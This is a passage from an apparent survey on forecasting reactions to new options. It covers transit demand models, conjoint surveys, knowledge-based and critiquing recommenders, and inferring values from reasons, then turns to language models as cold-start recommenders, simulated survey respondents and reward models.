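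Once BART was open, Train could check what this had missed. He first tested whether people valued the same attribute differently on the two systems. For example, a minute on a comfortable train might bother people less than a minute on a bus, and a walk through a station car park might bother them more than a walk along a pavement. None of the four differences he tested was statistically significant. But when he estimated a separate constant for walking to BART, it was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus. Something that wasn't in the model was putting people off, and judging by the model's weights, it must have been about as unwelcome as an extra half hour of walking a day.

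In the invented example, if the streets around the new station put people off as much as an extra £3 on the fare, the train's share would be 16% instead of 25%. Every choice between car and bus would be the same as before, so no survey of drivers and bus passengers could have revealed this effect.

The other problem was inaccurate walking times. The team took the 1975 times from a simulation of the bus network that planners expected in 1980. They removed the routes that didn't exist yet, but forgot to lengthen the walks. The average walk to the bus appeared to take 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample as in the later one, though the network had hardly changed. The understated times made buses look too convenient, which probably explains why the model overpredicted their use. Train called these conclusions tentative because the team was still recalculating the times by hand.

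McFadden later acknowledged that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons." The team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much access to BART by car or bus mattered.

### Choices among products that do not exist

McFadden thinks forecasters can now predict demand for new products much better by asking people about carefully designed hypothetical choices. Market researchers call this conjoint analysis. A respondent might see three phones with different prices, cameras and battery lives, pick one, and then do the same with a dozen other sets. A logit model turns the answers into weights for each feature. The phones don't have to exist, so a survey can include features that no product has yet, as *Reality Check* points out. It can also pair features that have never been sold together, to test whether they interact.

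People who choose a phone in a survey don't have to pay for it. *Reality Check* also notes that weights from such surveys often differ markedly from those inferred from actual purchases. *Improving predictive validity of choice based conjoint models* (Natter and Feurstein, 2000) compared a conjoint model with shop data for eight brands and found that the model did not predict real market shares accurately. A correction based on checkout records improved the predictions considerably. A cold item has no such records, so a forecaster would have to hope that a correction derived from older products also fits the new one.

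More realistic survey questions also improve forecasts. *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis* surveyed 2,679 music consumers before a streaming service launched, and contacted them again five months after the launch to see who had signed up. Two changes to the standard survey made its predictions more accurate. The first gave people a real stake in their answers, for example by making them buy something they had said they would buy. The second followed each choice with a question about whether they would really want the product. The second change is useful for options that don't exist yet, because nobody can be made to buy them.

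A conjoint model can also be better at predicting survey answers without being better at predicting sales. *Real world performance of choice-based conjoint models* examined four commercial studies covering 43 products, with about two years of sales data. Models that allowed for differences between respondents predicted held-back survey answers better than a model that treated everyone alike, but they predicted market shares no better. The market researcher Michael Heft argues that allowing for such differences can improve forecasts, based on a study that used interviews with shoppers in grocery stores to predict sales in the same stores. Both findings may be right, since differences between respondents are more likely to matter when the respondents are also the customers.

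There is not much evidence either way. Heft, whose paper is distributed by a company that sells conjoint software, concedes that few published studies show that the method predicts actual sales, and puts this down to companies keeping their results to themselves. (Researchers can now put the same questions to language models that simulate buyers, but this adds another link that needs checking against sales.)

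### Forecasting from familiar attributes

A more recent railway forecast was more accurate than BART's. Amsterdam opened a new metro line in July 2018 and reorganized its buses and trams around it. Dixit, Cats and colleagues fitted a logit model to 382,295 journeys from before the opening and used it to predict 563,210 journeys from afterwards (*Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, 2023). The model predicted that 37.7% of these would be by metro alone, and 37.8% were. Its predictions for tram alone and bus alone were also within half a percentage point. The largest error was for journeys that combined tram and metro, where it predicted 9.3% and the actual share was 8.2%.

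The researchers had one advantage over a real planner, because they only considered routes that enough passengers had used. But the main difference from BART is that Amsterdam already had a metro, so the model could use metro passengers' choices to estimate both what a minute on the metro was worth to them and a constant for the metro. When Dixit and colleagues made a minute count the same on every kind of vehicle, the predictions became much worse.

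Even so, most of the weights changed significantly once the line was open, and the constants for tram and metro fell by about half. The model had still predicted the shares correctly, so a correct total is weak evidence that a model's weights are right. The errors might have mattered much more if the city had used the original weights to decide whether to build deeper stations or run more trains.

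An option made entirely of familiar attributes can therefore still surprise us, because no list of attributes is complete and the forecast has to assume that the unlisted ones match those of some older option. We can check how much the forecast depends on this assumption by varying it. In the invented example, if the train's unmeasured qualities could be worth anything from £3 less than the bus's to £3 more, its share could be anywhere from 16% to 38%. We can also start from a different older option. For example, we could predict opinion on kidney sales by starting from kidney donations and adjusting for payment, or by starting from car sales and adjusting for the involvement of the body. If the two predictions are far apart, at least one of the starting points has an important attribute that isn't on the list.

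If they agree, the new option may still have something that neither starting point has, as the walk to a BART station apparently did. A few early reactions can reveal it. The model had predicted that about 48 of the 635 commuters would walk to BART, so finding only four was enough to show that something was wrong.

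## Predicting from stated needs, rules and reasons

The BART forecasters inferred what commuters cared about from their past choices. With a knowledge-based recommender, people state their needs, and the system uses rules to work out which items would meet them.

### Matching needs to products

Such a system requires knowledge of the items' features, what the items are good for, and what this person needs now. Burke considers the last kind of knowledge the hardest to get.

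Felfernig, Reiterer and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Direct Diagnosis and Repair Techniques*, use a very small computer shop as an example. It sells three computers:

| Computer | Processor | Motherboard | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | Silver | €600 |
| 2 | S | Silver | €600 |
| 3 | S | Diamond | €800 |

An expert has written rules, or constraints, for the shop. Buyers who want a computer for scientific work must not get processor D or a Silver motherboard. The price must not exceed the buyer's limit, and the computer must contain any particular part the buyer asks for. Someone who wants to do scientific work and can spend €1,000 therefore gets computer 3.

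Now suppose the shop adds computer 4, with processor S, a Diamond motherboard and a price of €700. The system can recommend it to the same buyer immediately, without any ratings, because the rules refer only to a computer's parts and price.

Often several items satisfy all the constraints, so the system has to rank them. One common method is multi-attribute utility, which scores each item on a few dimensions and adds up the scores using weights that reflect what matters to the person:

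$$\text{utility}(i) = \sum_d w_d \, s_d(i)$$

Here $s_d(i)$ is item $i$'s score on dimension $d$, and $w_d$ is the weight of that dimension. Suppose two people want a computer for browsing the internet, so all four are suitable. One cares equally about economy and speed, while the other gives economy 80% of the weight. With invented scores out of 10, the results are:

| Computer | Economy | Speed | Utility, equal weights | Utility, 80% economy |
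|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 (new) | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

The new computer ranks first for one buyer and third for the other. This is an additive model, like the ones economists fit to people's choices, except that the weights come from what people say about themselves.

### When nothing fits

Suppose a buyer wants a computer for scientific work, has up to €1,700 to spend, and asks for a Silver motherboard and processor D. No computer meets all four requirements. The system looks for conflicts, meaning the smallest sets of requirements that cannot all hold at once. The two conflicts here are between scientific work and processor D, and between scientific work and the Silver motherboard.

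The buyer can resolve both by giving up the two parts, which leaves computers 3 and 4, or by giving up scientific work, which leaves computer 1. Felfernig and colleagues call each of these sets of requirements a "diagnosis." Their software finds one by splitting the list of requirements in half. If dropping one half would leave something to sell, the software searches only that half and keeps narrowing it down.

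The software treats the requirements people enter first as the most important, so it starts by suggesting that this buyer give up the parts. The shop can also mark some facts as fixed, such as the buyer's country, so that the software never suggests changing them. Uta and colleagues describe a version that uses each person's own ranking of their requirements, so two people whose requirements conflict in the same way can get different suggestions.

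A similar procedure could help when no policy can give people everything they ask for. It would show them which demands conflict and let them choose between compromises.

### Like this, but cheaper

Many people can't say how much economy matters to them, but they can look at an item and say what is wrong with it. In a method called critiquing, the system shows an example, the person asks for a change, and the system looks for a similar item with that change. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021) credits the first such recommender to a project called FindMe, which also led to Burke's restaurant guide, Entree.

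In one of Burke's examples, a user enters a favourite restaurant in Los Angeles that combines Asian and French cooking. Entree suggests Yoshi's Cafe, a similar restaurant in Chicago. The user clicks "Less $$", and Entree removes every restaurant that isn't cheaper, then sorts the rest by similarity. The new suggestion is Lulu's, which is cheaper and still serves creative Asian food but lacks the French influence. The user can decide whether the saving is worth losing the French influence without first giving that influence a numerical value.

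A critique also includes a reason. Suppose Alice and Bob both reject the same restaurant, but she clicks "Less $$" and he clicks "Nicer". A system that records only the rejections would treat their tastes as similar, when they probably want opposite things. Burke found that a version of Entree that also used collaborative filtering made better recommendations when it used these reasons.

Critiques could help with proposals that nobody has tried. For example, a person who can't say how they weigh privacy against safety may still be able to say that they would accept street cameras if the police deleted the footage sooner.

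### What the rules cost

Burke describes Entree's knowledge as fairly shallow, though it included a network of about 150 cuisines. Many restaurants still matched equally well, and the system in effect chose among them at random. It would have needed more detailed descriptions or finer comparison rules to tell them apart.

Stating a utility function can be a lot of work for the user too. Burke thinks it might be feasible for items with a few features, such as price, quality and delivery date, but not for films or news articles. Someone who switches from looking for a sports car to a family car has to state a new function, because features such as interior space and fuel economy now matter differently.

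Rules also need maintenance. If a new version of processor D is good enough for scientific work, the old rule will still exclude it, however many scientists would like it. Experts can catch such errors by writing test cases, which are combinations the system should allow. In Felfernig and colleagues' example, one test requires the system to allow scientific work with processor D and a Silver motherboard. The test fails, and the software identifies the two rules that block this combination. An expert still has to decide whether to change the rules or the test.

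Uta and colleagues report that the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the effort experts and engineers need to turn expertise into rules, is still a problem everywhere. One remedy is to ask experts simple questions about which items suit which requirements, then generate rules from the answers. Another is to use a language model, as in *From Weights to Words* (2026), where a model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, worded so that they could apply to other options too.

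If the expert knows that processor D is unsuitable for scientific work because it is too slow, they can also judge a processor that no rule mentions. The reason covers more new cases than the rule.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx proposes predicting people's values in much the same way. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health, and from the harm a scorpion could do.

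The inference works because many values are instrumental, meaning that we value one thing because we expect it to help bring about or prevent another. In de Font-Reaulx's main example, if we know that Miriam wants to avoid flu and thinks the flu vaccine helps, we can infer that she values being vaccinated. If we instead see her get the injection, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu.

He gives a formula for the value of an outcome $o$:

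$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The intrinsic value $r(o)$ is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake. The rest is its expected impact on other outcomes, $x_1$ to $x_n$, that the person values. For one such outcome $x$, the impact is

$$\big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

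The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $P$ is how likely the person thinks something is. The first bracket is the expected value if $o$ happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't.

Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 15% without the vaccine and 5% with it. The impact on flu is then −5 − (−15) = 10. She also expects a sore arm, worth −2, if she has the injection and not otherwise. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, then

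$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = 0 + 10 - 2 = 8$$

If she were already immune, the vaccine would have no impact on flu and its value would be −2. If flu were three times as bad for her, the value would be 28.

These probabilities have to describe the vaccine's effect, not who gets it. Suppose only nurses get vaccinated. Because they meet so many patients, 15% of them still catch flu, compared with 10% of everyone else. If we put those percentages into the formula, the vaccine seems harmful. De Font-Reaulx's full version therefore uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operator, which represents changing one thing while leaving its causes alone. For an office worker, the formula then compares that worker's risk with and without the vaccine.

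We also have to avoid counting the same effect twice. If flu would cost Miriam a week's pay and her −100 already includes this, we shouldn't add the lost pay as a separate outcome.

De Font-Reaulx argues that AI researchers have overlooked this structure because they usually represent values with a utility function, which can show that Miriam values being vaccinated but not why. One common method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from people's behaviour what they find rewarding. A system using it might infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then predict that she would want the injection even if flu had died out.

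An experiment by Anthropic shows how much the reasons for a preference can matter. Researchers trained two language models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One model's documents explained them by affordability, and the other's by support for America. The researchers then trained both models on identical examples of the preferences, but the models applied different values to new cases. The experiment was about what AI models learn to value, but someone predicting a person's values from past choices alone faces the same ambiguity, because different values can explain the same choices.

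### Reaching outcomes without precedent

When an outcome has no precedent, statistical methods have no earlier reactions to generalize from, so de Font-Reaulx thinks they fail there. Reasons can still help us predict how people would value the outcome. For example, nobody has experienced a year-long failure of every electricity grid in the world, but we can work out that water pumps would stop, food would spoil and hospitals would struggle. People already have strong feelings about thirst, hunger and untreated illness, so we can be confident that they would want to prevent such a failure.

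A content-based recommender could make the same prediction if the description of the disaster mentioned hunger and illness. The advantage of de Font-Reaulx's approach is that a causal model can supply consequences the description leaves out.

The formula is better at predicting whether people would welcome an outcome than how strongly they would feel about it. To work out how much people would give up to prevent a year without electricity, we need to know how bad they would consider hunger on that scale, and we may not be able to infer this from their judgments of smaller famines. The formula is also additive, so it can't account for interactions between effects unless we treat combinations as outcomes of their own. For example, losing hospitals may be much worse when people are also short of clean water.

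### When the causes or basic values are wrong

A small mistake about causes can reverse the prediction. If Miriam thinks the vaccine lowers her risk only from 15% to 14%, its value to her is 1 − 2 = −1, and she should refuse it. The probabilities for something that has never happened may be little more than guesses.

The best reply is that an AI system that can bring about an outcome needs a good causal model anyway, and that we can often test causal claims without asking anyone about their values. This reply is strong for the effects the system is trying to produce but weaker for side effects. BART's engineers built a working railway, but the forecasters missed that something about walking to its stations put people off.

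The method also requires us to know some values already. De Font-Reaulx notes that a man who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. Similarly, Miriam may have had the injection to avoid being ill, to protect her grandmother or because her employer insisted. Depending on her motive, we would predict different reactions to a new drug that prevents symptoms but doesn't stop people spreading the virus.

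We can narrow down the possibilities by gathering more evidence or asking Miriam. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fits a Bayesian model to choices in economic games and concludes that we can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail, with a realistic measure of uncertainty. Researchers can control the payoffs in those games, whereas Miriam's reasons could come from any part of her life.

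### Things people value for their own sake

A chain of reasons has to end somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. The formula doesn't predict values at the end of such a chain. If people came to value some new kind of art, or to object to copying human beings whatever the consequences, the value would be in $r(o)$, and we would have to learn it another way.

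The term $r(o)$ plays much the same role as the constant that Train could estimate only after BART had opened. We can assume it is zero at first and correct it once people react. Catastrophes do so much harm to things people already value that an unknown intrinsic value would seldom change people's overall judgment. Intrinsic value matters more when an outcome's effects are mild or mixed, as they are for many proposals about new technology.

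An instrumental value may also outlast the reason for it. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* describes values as mental representations that encode what the brain has learned about how rewarding things are. On this view, a person who saved money during years of poverty might still value saving after becoming rich. If we estimated how much that person values another pound from their current needs, our estimate would be too low.

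### Do stated reasons predict new judgments?

People don't always know or mention their reasons. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) asked 13 people to explain their earlier choices between screen designs. They focused on different things, such as readability or visual polish, and left some considerations out of their explanations. Their choices were still fairly stable, as they kept 92.7% of them when given the chance to revise.

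Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, tested whether language models can use a person's reasons to predict that person's other views. They interviewed people about health care, surveillance and zoning (the rules on what can be built where), and kept data from 54 people who passed their checks. They also asked how particular changes would affect people's opinions, for instance if surveillance footage were stored for only two days. The models had to predict people's current views and their opinions after each change. Predictions of opinions after a change counted as correct if they were within two points on a ten-point scale, or within one on a five-point scale.

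| Basis for the prediction | Current views | Views after a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, the person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, the person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 84.8% | 85.7% |

A person's reasons helped predict their views on the same topic, but hardly helped GPT-4o predict their views on other topics. This is a problem for de Font-Reaulx's approach, which relies on basic values that apply across topics. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a topic and don't form a consistent picture of the person. But people's reasons about cameras may reveal little about their views on housing. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the two models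 it used for the comparison across topics are now old.

On health care, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a reason would change a person's view, but 89% of the time about the direction of the change.

*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) proposes a more explicit method, in which a language model interviews a person and turns the answers into a graph of what the person thinks causes what. In its example, someone says people worry less about privacy when they know how the data is used. Raising "transparency" in the graph then lowers the estimated probability that this person opposes surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. The example illustrates the calculation but doesn't test whether the person would really change their mind.

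The paper also considers the objections that people hold contradictory beliefs and that they often invent reasons after making up their minds. It argues that contradictions have causes a model can represent, and that even invented reasons draw on memories and values. This is plausible, but someone who invented a reason for an earlier choice may not like a new option that fits that reason.

Another danger is inferring too much from a reason. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a language model infers new preferences from the reasons behind known ones. The paper gives the example of someone who likes bullet points in work emails. The model can reasonably infer that this person would like a structured summary of a meeting, but not that they are impatient and want blunt replies in casual conversation.

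### Values that rest on false beliefs

Suppose Miriam wrongly believes that the vaccine would raise her risk of flu from 15% to 20%. By her own probabilities, its value is −5 − 2 = −7. If it would actually lower her risk to 5%, the same formula gives 10 − 2 = 8. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should act on what people want or on what they would want if their beliefs were more accurate. The same question arises for the smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

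His approach at least keeps beliefs and values apart. A system could calculate both figures for Miriam, show her that the difference comes from a single belief, and give her the evidence. If she changes that belief, the difference disappears. A system that learned only from her refusals would record that she dislikes vaccines.

This doesn't help when there is no time to ask, or when she sees the evidence and still disagrees. Always acting on people's actual beliefs could mean helping the smoker die early, but correcting every belief could remove what matters most to someone. A person may fast because they believe God commands it, and a system that replaced this belief with its own might conclude that the fast has no value. A possible compromise is to correct only the beliefs the person would want checked. Miriam presumably wants to know what the vaccine does, but the person who fasts may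 not want a machine to check their belief about God.

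## Using a language model as the source of knowledge

A knowledge-based recommender contains only what experts have written into its rules. A language model picks up much of the same knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. For example, many people have described dinners by the sea as romantic, so the model can learn that association without an expert writing a rule about ocean views.

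### From a description to a score

The most direct method is to give the model a list of what a person has liked and a description of the new item, and ask whether the person will like it. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the system can use the probability of "Yes" as a score:

$$\text{score}_{ui} = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{history of } u,\ \text{description of } i)$$

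If the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.6 for a new war film and 0.2 for a new cartoon, the war film ranks higher for this person, although nobody has rated either.

The model can also reason in writing before it answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this at Netflix in *LLM Reasoning for Cold-Start Item Recommendation*. In one version, the model sorts a person's viewing history into strands, such as films with a favourite actor or in a favourite genre. It scores each candidate on each strand, gives each strand a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. If the actor strand has a weight of 0.6 and the genre strand 0.4, a new film that scores 9 for actor and 5 for genre gets 5.4 + 2 = 7.4. This is the same multi-attribute utility calculation as in the computer shop example, except that the model chooses the dimensions, scores and weights.

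A language model can also simulate people's first reactions to a new item, which an ordinary recommender then learns from. *Large Language Model Simulator for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a large shopping site. The system uses embeddings to pick out a small group of users who might want a new product, asks a language model whether each of them would, and keeps 20 for whom the answer is "Yes". It then fits the product's vector as if those 20 people had clicked on it, without changing their own vectors. In a two-week trial, new products got 7.25% more clicks in their first two hours than with ALDI, the method that copies a collaborative model's scores, and the value of sales rose by 16.9%.

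*Selecting User Histories to Generate LLM Users for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Subbaraman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to imitate customers choosing between two new products. The recommender then learned to score the chosen product above the other. With the best choice of customers to imitate, Recall@50 rose from 1.05% to 2.65% for new beauty products but fell from 5.55% to 4.69% for old ones.

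The recommender may have learned more from the simulation about the products than about the people. When the researchers randomly chose which customers the language model would imitate, recall for new beauty products rose by 110% among those customers and by 107% among everyone else. For sports products, the increases were 217% and 155%, so customers the model had never imitated still got most of the benefit.

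### Ranking new titles at Netflix

Li and colleagues tested their reasoning methods on titles launched after the language model's training had ended. For each viewer, the model ranked 50 titles, made up of the 40 that Netflix's own system had placed highest and 10 new ones. The viewer had gone on to play one of the new titles, and the researchers measured how often the model ranked it first.

The reported results are all relative changes. Having the model summarize the viewer's interests and reason from the summary, instead of answering directly, raised the score by 11.4% for plays of any kind and by 22.6% for "discovery", meaning plays of something unfamiliar to the viewer. More elaborate reasoning wasn't reliably better. The method with strands and weights did 16.7% better on all plays than a short form of reasoning over a longer history, but 6.4% worse on discovery.

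Further training helped too, but the training data contained only old titles. One version was trained first to imitate successful examples of reasoning and then with rewards for correct answers. This raised its discovery score by 33% on old titles but only 0.3% on new ones.

Li and colleagues report that their models beat Netflix's production system by up to 8% on discovery of old titles, but the production system was far ahead on all plays of those titles. For new titles, they compared language-model methods only with one another, so we can't tell whether any of them would beat a good content tower.

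### Getting onto the list

Dong, Qin and colleagues compared language models with strong alternatives in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation*, the study that found so many new items in tests split by date. Large services usually work in two stages. A fast retrieval method picks a few hundred candidates from the catalogue, and a slower model ranks them. An item has to survive both stages:

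$$P(\text{in top 10}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{in top 10} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The researchers tested ranking alone by putting the item the person chose into every list of candidates. They tested retrieval by checking how often that item appeared among 200 candidates when they hadn't added it.

| | Share of chosen items that were new | Top 10 when always listed: best other method | Top 10 when always listed: language model | Retrieved by best single method |
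|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft products | 35% | 25.2% | 14.1% | 4.6% |
| Video games | 70% | 23.3% | 21.1% | 4.7% |
| News | 91% | 9.3% | 16.9% | 4.6% |
| Films | 64% | 60.2% | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Restaurants | 32% | 27.4% | 8.9% | 22.9% |

The language model, Qwen3-32B, won only on news, where there is plenty of text and little record of behaviour. Even there, retrieval found the right article in only 4.6% of cases, so even a perfect ranker could not have succeeded more often than that. When the researchers ran both stages together with a smaller language model, the chosen item reached the top 10 in at most 1.4% of cases in any domain.

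Better retrieval would not have been enough. When the language model reordered the candidates in a test with 1,000 restaurant users, it moved 37 correct items out of the top 10 and only 6 into it. A small conventional model trained on people's choices improved the order of the candidates in all five domains.

The choice of wrong answers also affects the result, because methods that favour popular items do badly when the wrong answers are popular. When the wrong answers were mostly popular games, the best collaborative method fell from 15.7% to 8.4%, while the smaller language model rose from 14.3% to 17.1%.

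The results from Netflix and the five domains are compatible. At Netflix, the right title was always among the candidates, and the comparison on new titles included no conventional method. Dong and colleagues found that conventional methods usually outperformed the language models, but they prompted those models without training them on people's choices.

In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on Netflix's viewing records and tested it for four weeks on about 10% of the service's traffic. It beat the production system by 0.006% on the company's main measure, a tiny but statistically significant gain. The test covered the whole catalogue, so it doesn't show how well the model handles new titles.

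A language model may also contain useful knowledge that asking it for a ranking doesn't bring out. *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?* (Kusano, Abe and Takeoka, 2025) gave each method one item that a person had liked and 50 candidates, three of which the person went on to choose. A random top 10 would contain 20% of the right items. Qwen3-8B's top 10 contained 20.5% when it was asked for a ranking, while the top 10 from an embedding model trained with its help contained 51.4%. The items were not new, and prompts with 50 long descriptions may have put the ranking method at a disadvantage. Still, a poor ranking is weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

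### Predicting answers to survey questions

Predicting opinions is closer to predicting values than predicting purchases is. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) treated the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, much like a table of ratings. They used the answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, and reduced each one to agreement or disagreement.

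Their model represents each answer with three embeddings of 50 numbers each. One stands for the question and comes from its wording, by way of a language model called Alpaca-7B. The others stand for the person and the survey year, and the model learns them from the answers, as matrix factorization learns its vectors. It joins the three into one list, $x_0$, and passes it through three layers of the form

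$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, and training sets the weights $W_l$ and $b_l$. The multiplication lets the features interact. For example, a person's politics could affect an answer about vaccine mandates differently during a pandemic. Further layers turn the result into a probability that the person agrees.

Kim and Lee measure accuracy by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

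| | Some answers missing | Question missing in some years | Question never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for individuals | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual shares who agree | above 0.98 | above 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Predicted shares within 5 points of the actual ones | 91.9% | 73.6% | 17.5% |

The model accurately predicts answers to warm items, which are questions the survey asked in other years. For example, the survey asked one question about same-sex marriage only from 2006 to 2018, but the model's estimates for earlier years closely followed other organizations' polls. The model is less accurate on cold items, which are questions the survey never asked. It still does better than chance, but a politician who relied on it to estimate support for a new policy would usually be off by more than ten percentage points.

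Kim and Lee withheld these questions at random, and the survey's questions come in groups on the same theme, so many of the withheld questions were probably similar to ones in the training data. Answers to a question about an issue that had never come up before would presumably be harder to predict.

This is an early result from a small language model. A better model might score higher, since two others did worse, with AUCs of 0.661 and 0.573, and the weakest was by far the smallest. But when Kim and Lee gave the much larger GPT-4o facts about a person and ten of that person's related answers, it did about as well as their own model on questions that had never been asked.

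### Simulated people matched to real ones

Researchers have since given language models far more information about each person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, for building simulated versions of those people, called digital twins. It also cites an earlier study in which language models given transcripts of interviews with people reproduced those people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

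Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 data back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and asked each person's twin the same questions. Accuracy is one minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

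| What the language model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given all the extra answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The interview study reported a much higher figure, but it compared answers across questions for each person, and a model can do well on that measure just by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with.

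The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of ten people would give about as accurate an estimate. If ten people have experienced a new option, asking them may therefore be as useful as simulating thousands of people.

### New features and new kinds of product

Companies can also train a language model on an old survey and use it to simulate a new one. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) did this with conjoint surveys of hypothetical products. About 300 people per survey made 12 choices each, from which the researchers estimated how much people would pay for each feature.

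Before GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on surveys, its answers implied that shoppers would pay extra for toothpaste that tastes of cucumber or pancakes. Real respondents disliked both flavours and would have wanted about $7 off for pancake. After training on a survey about mint, cinnamon and strawberry toothpaste, the model correctly predicted that people would dislike the new flavours, though it put the discount for pancake at only $2.40. For a laptop with a built-in projector, the model's estimate without survey training was about $1,074, more than three times the human figure. After training on a survey about ordinary laptops, its estimate was close to the human figure.

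A logit model fitted to the same laptop survey could not have estimated the value of the projector, because the survey did not include that feature. The language model already had some information about projectors from its training text, and the survey seems to have corrected its estimates of how much people pay for laptop features.

The method failed on a new category. When Brand and colleagues used the laptop survey to predict choices among tablets, the estimates for brand, storage and memory moved further from the human ones. The estimate for screen size got closer but had the wrong sign. This may be partly because the tablets fell at or below the bottom of the range in the laptop survey. They had 4 or 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8 to 32 for the laptops. The model had to extrapolate both to a new category and beyond the observed range, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

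Differences between groups of customers were also hard to predict. Men would pay $50 less for a MacBook than for a rival laptop, while women would pay $249 more. Even after training on data that included each customer's gender and income, the model predicted that men would pay $45 more and women $57 more. All these comparisons are with survey answers rather than purchases.

### New to the recommender but not to the language model

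Researchers can withhold a film's ratings when they test a recommender that uses a language model, but they usually can't withhold what people have written about the film. The model may have trained on thousands of reviews, a problem researchers call contamination. Its prediction could then rest on other people's reactions, and we would learn little from a good score about how well it handles options that nobody has reacted to yet.

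Huang and colleagues tested their simulator offline on well-known films that they had merely designated as cold, so contamination could explain some of the improvements. Their trial on newly listed products is better evidence, because few people can have reviewed a product in its first two hours.

Contamination should usually help the language model, so its failures are stronger evidence than its successes. In the five-domain test, it did badly on films even though its training text must have contained a lot about them. Its success on news is less certain because the articles were several years old when developers trained the model.

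The 0.701 that Kim and Lee report for questions the survey never asked could also be too high, because other pollsters may have asked the same questions and newspapers may have printed the results. Kim and Lee found no significant difference between 2021, when the language model's training text ended, and earlier years. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorized people's answers, but its training text could still have included results from older polls.

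Researchers can exclude contamination by using items that appeared after the language model's training ended, as Li and colleagues did at Netflix. The model must also have no access to web search. Even then, a new series may be based on an old novel, and critics may have discussed its cast months before the launch, so researchers should check what people had already written about each item. Researchers can also invent new material and collect human reactions to it after the model is finished, as Peng and colleagues did. Brand and colleagues also collected new human answers, and used product features that were not yet on the market.

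Tests of this kind also show how a model's performance changes as its knowledge gets out of date. *GenRec* adds a second round of training, on recent viewing records, to a language model that Netflix updates less often. The second round improved rankings by 35–50% when the underlying model was fresh, and by about 80% two weeks later, partly because what people were watching had changed.

The training text may contain opinions even about outcomes that nobody has experienced. Novelists and philosophers have written about copying people for decades, and an AI system could reasonably use what they wrote. But people's reactions to an imagined outcome can be a poor guide to how they react to the real one, as the speed-dating experiment showed. A fair test would give a language model only text from before some technology existed, including speculation about it, and have the model predict how people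 judged the technology once they had lived with it.

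## Building AI preference models that work like recommenders

Language models can also learn from human judgements to predict which of a chatbot's responses people will prefer. These models, called reward models, score the responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Some recent reward models borrow the structure of a recommender system, with responses as the items.

### Learning scores from pairwise choices

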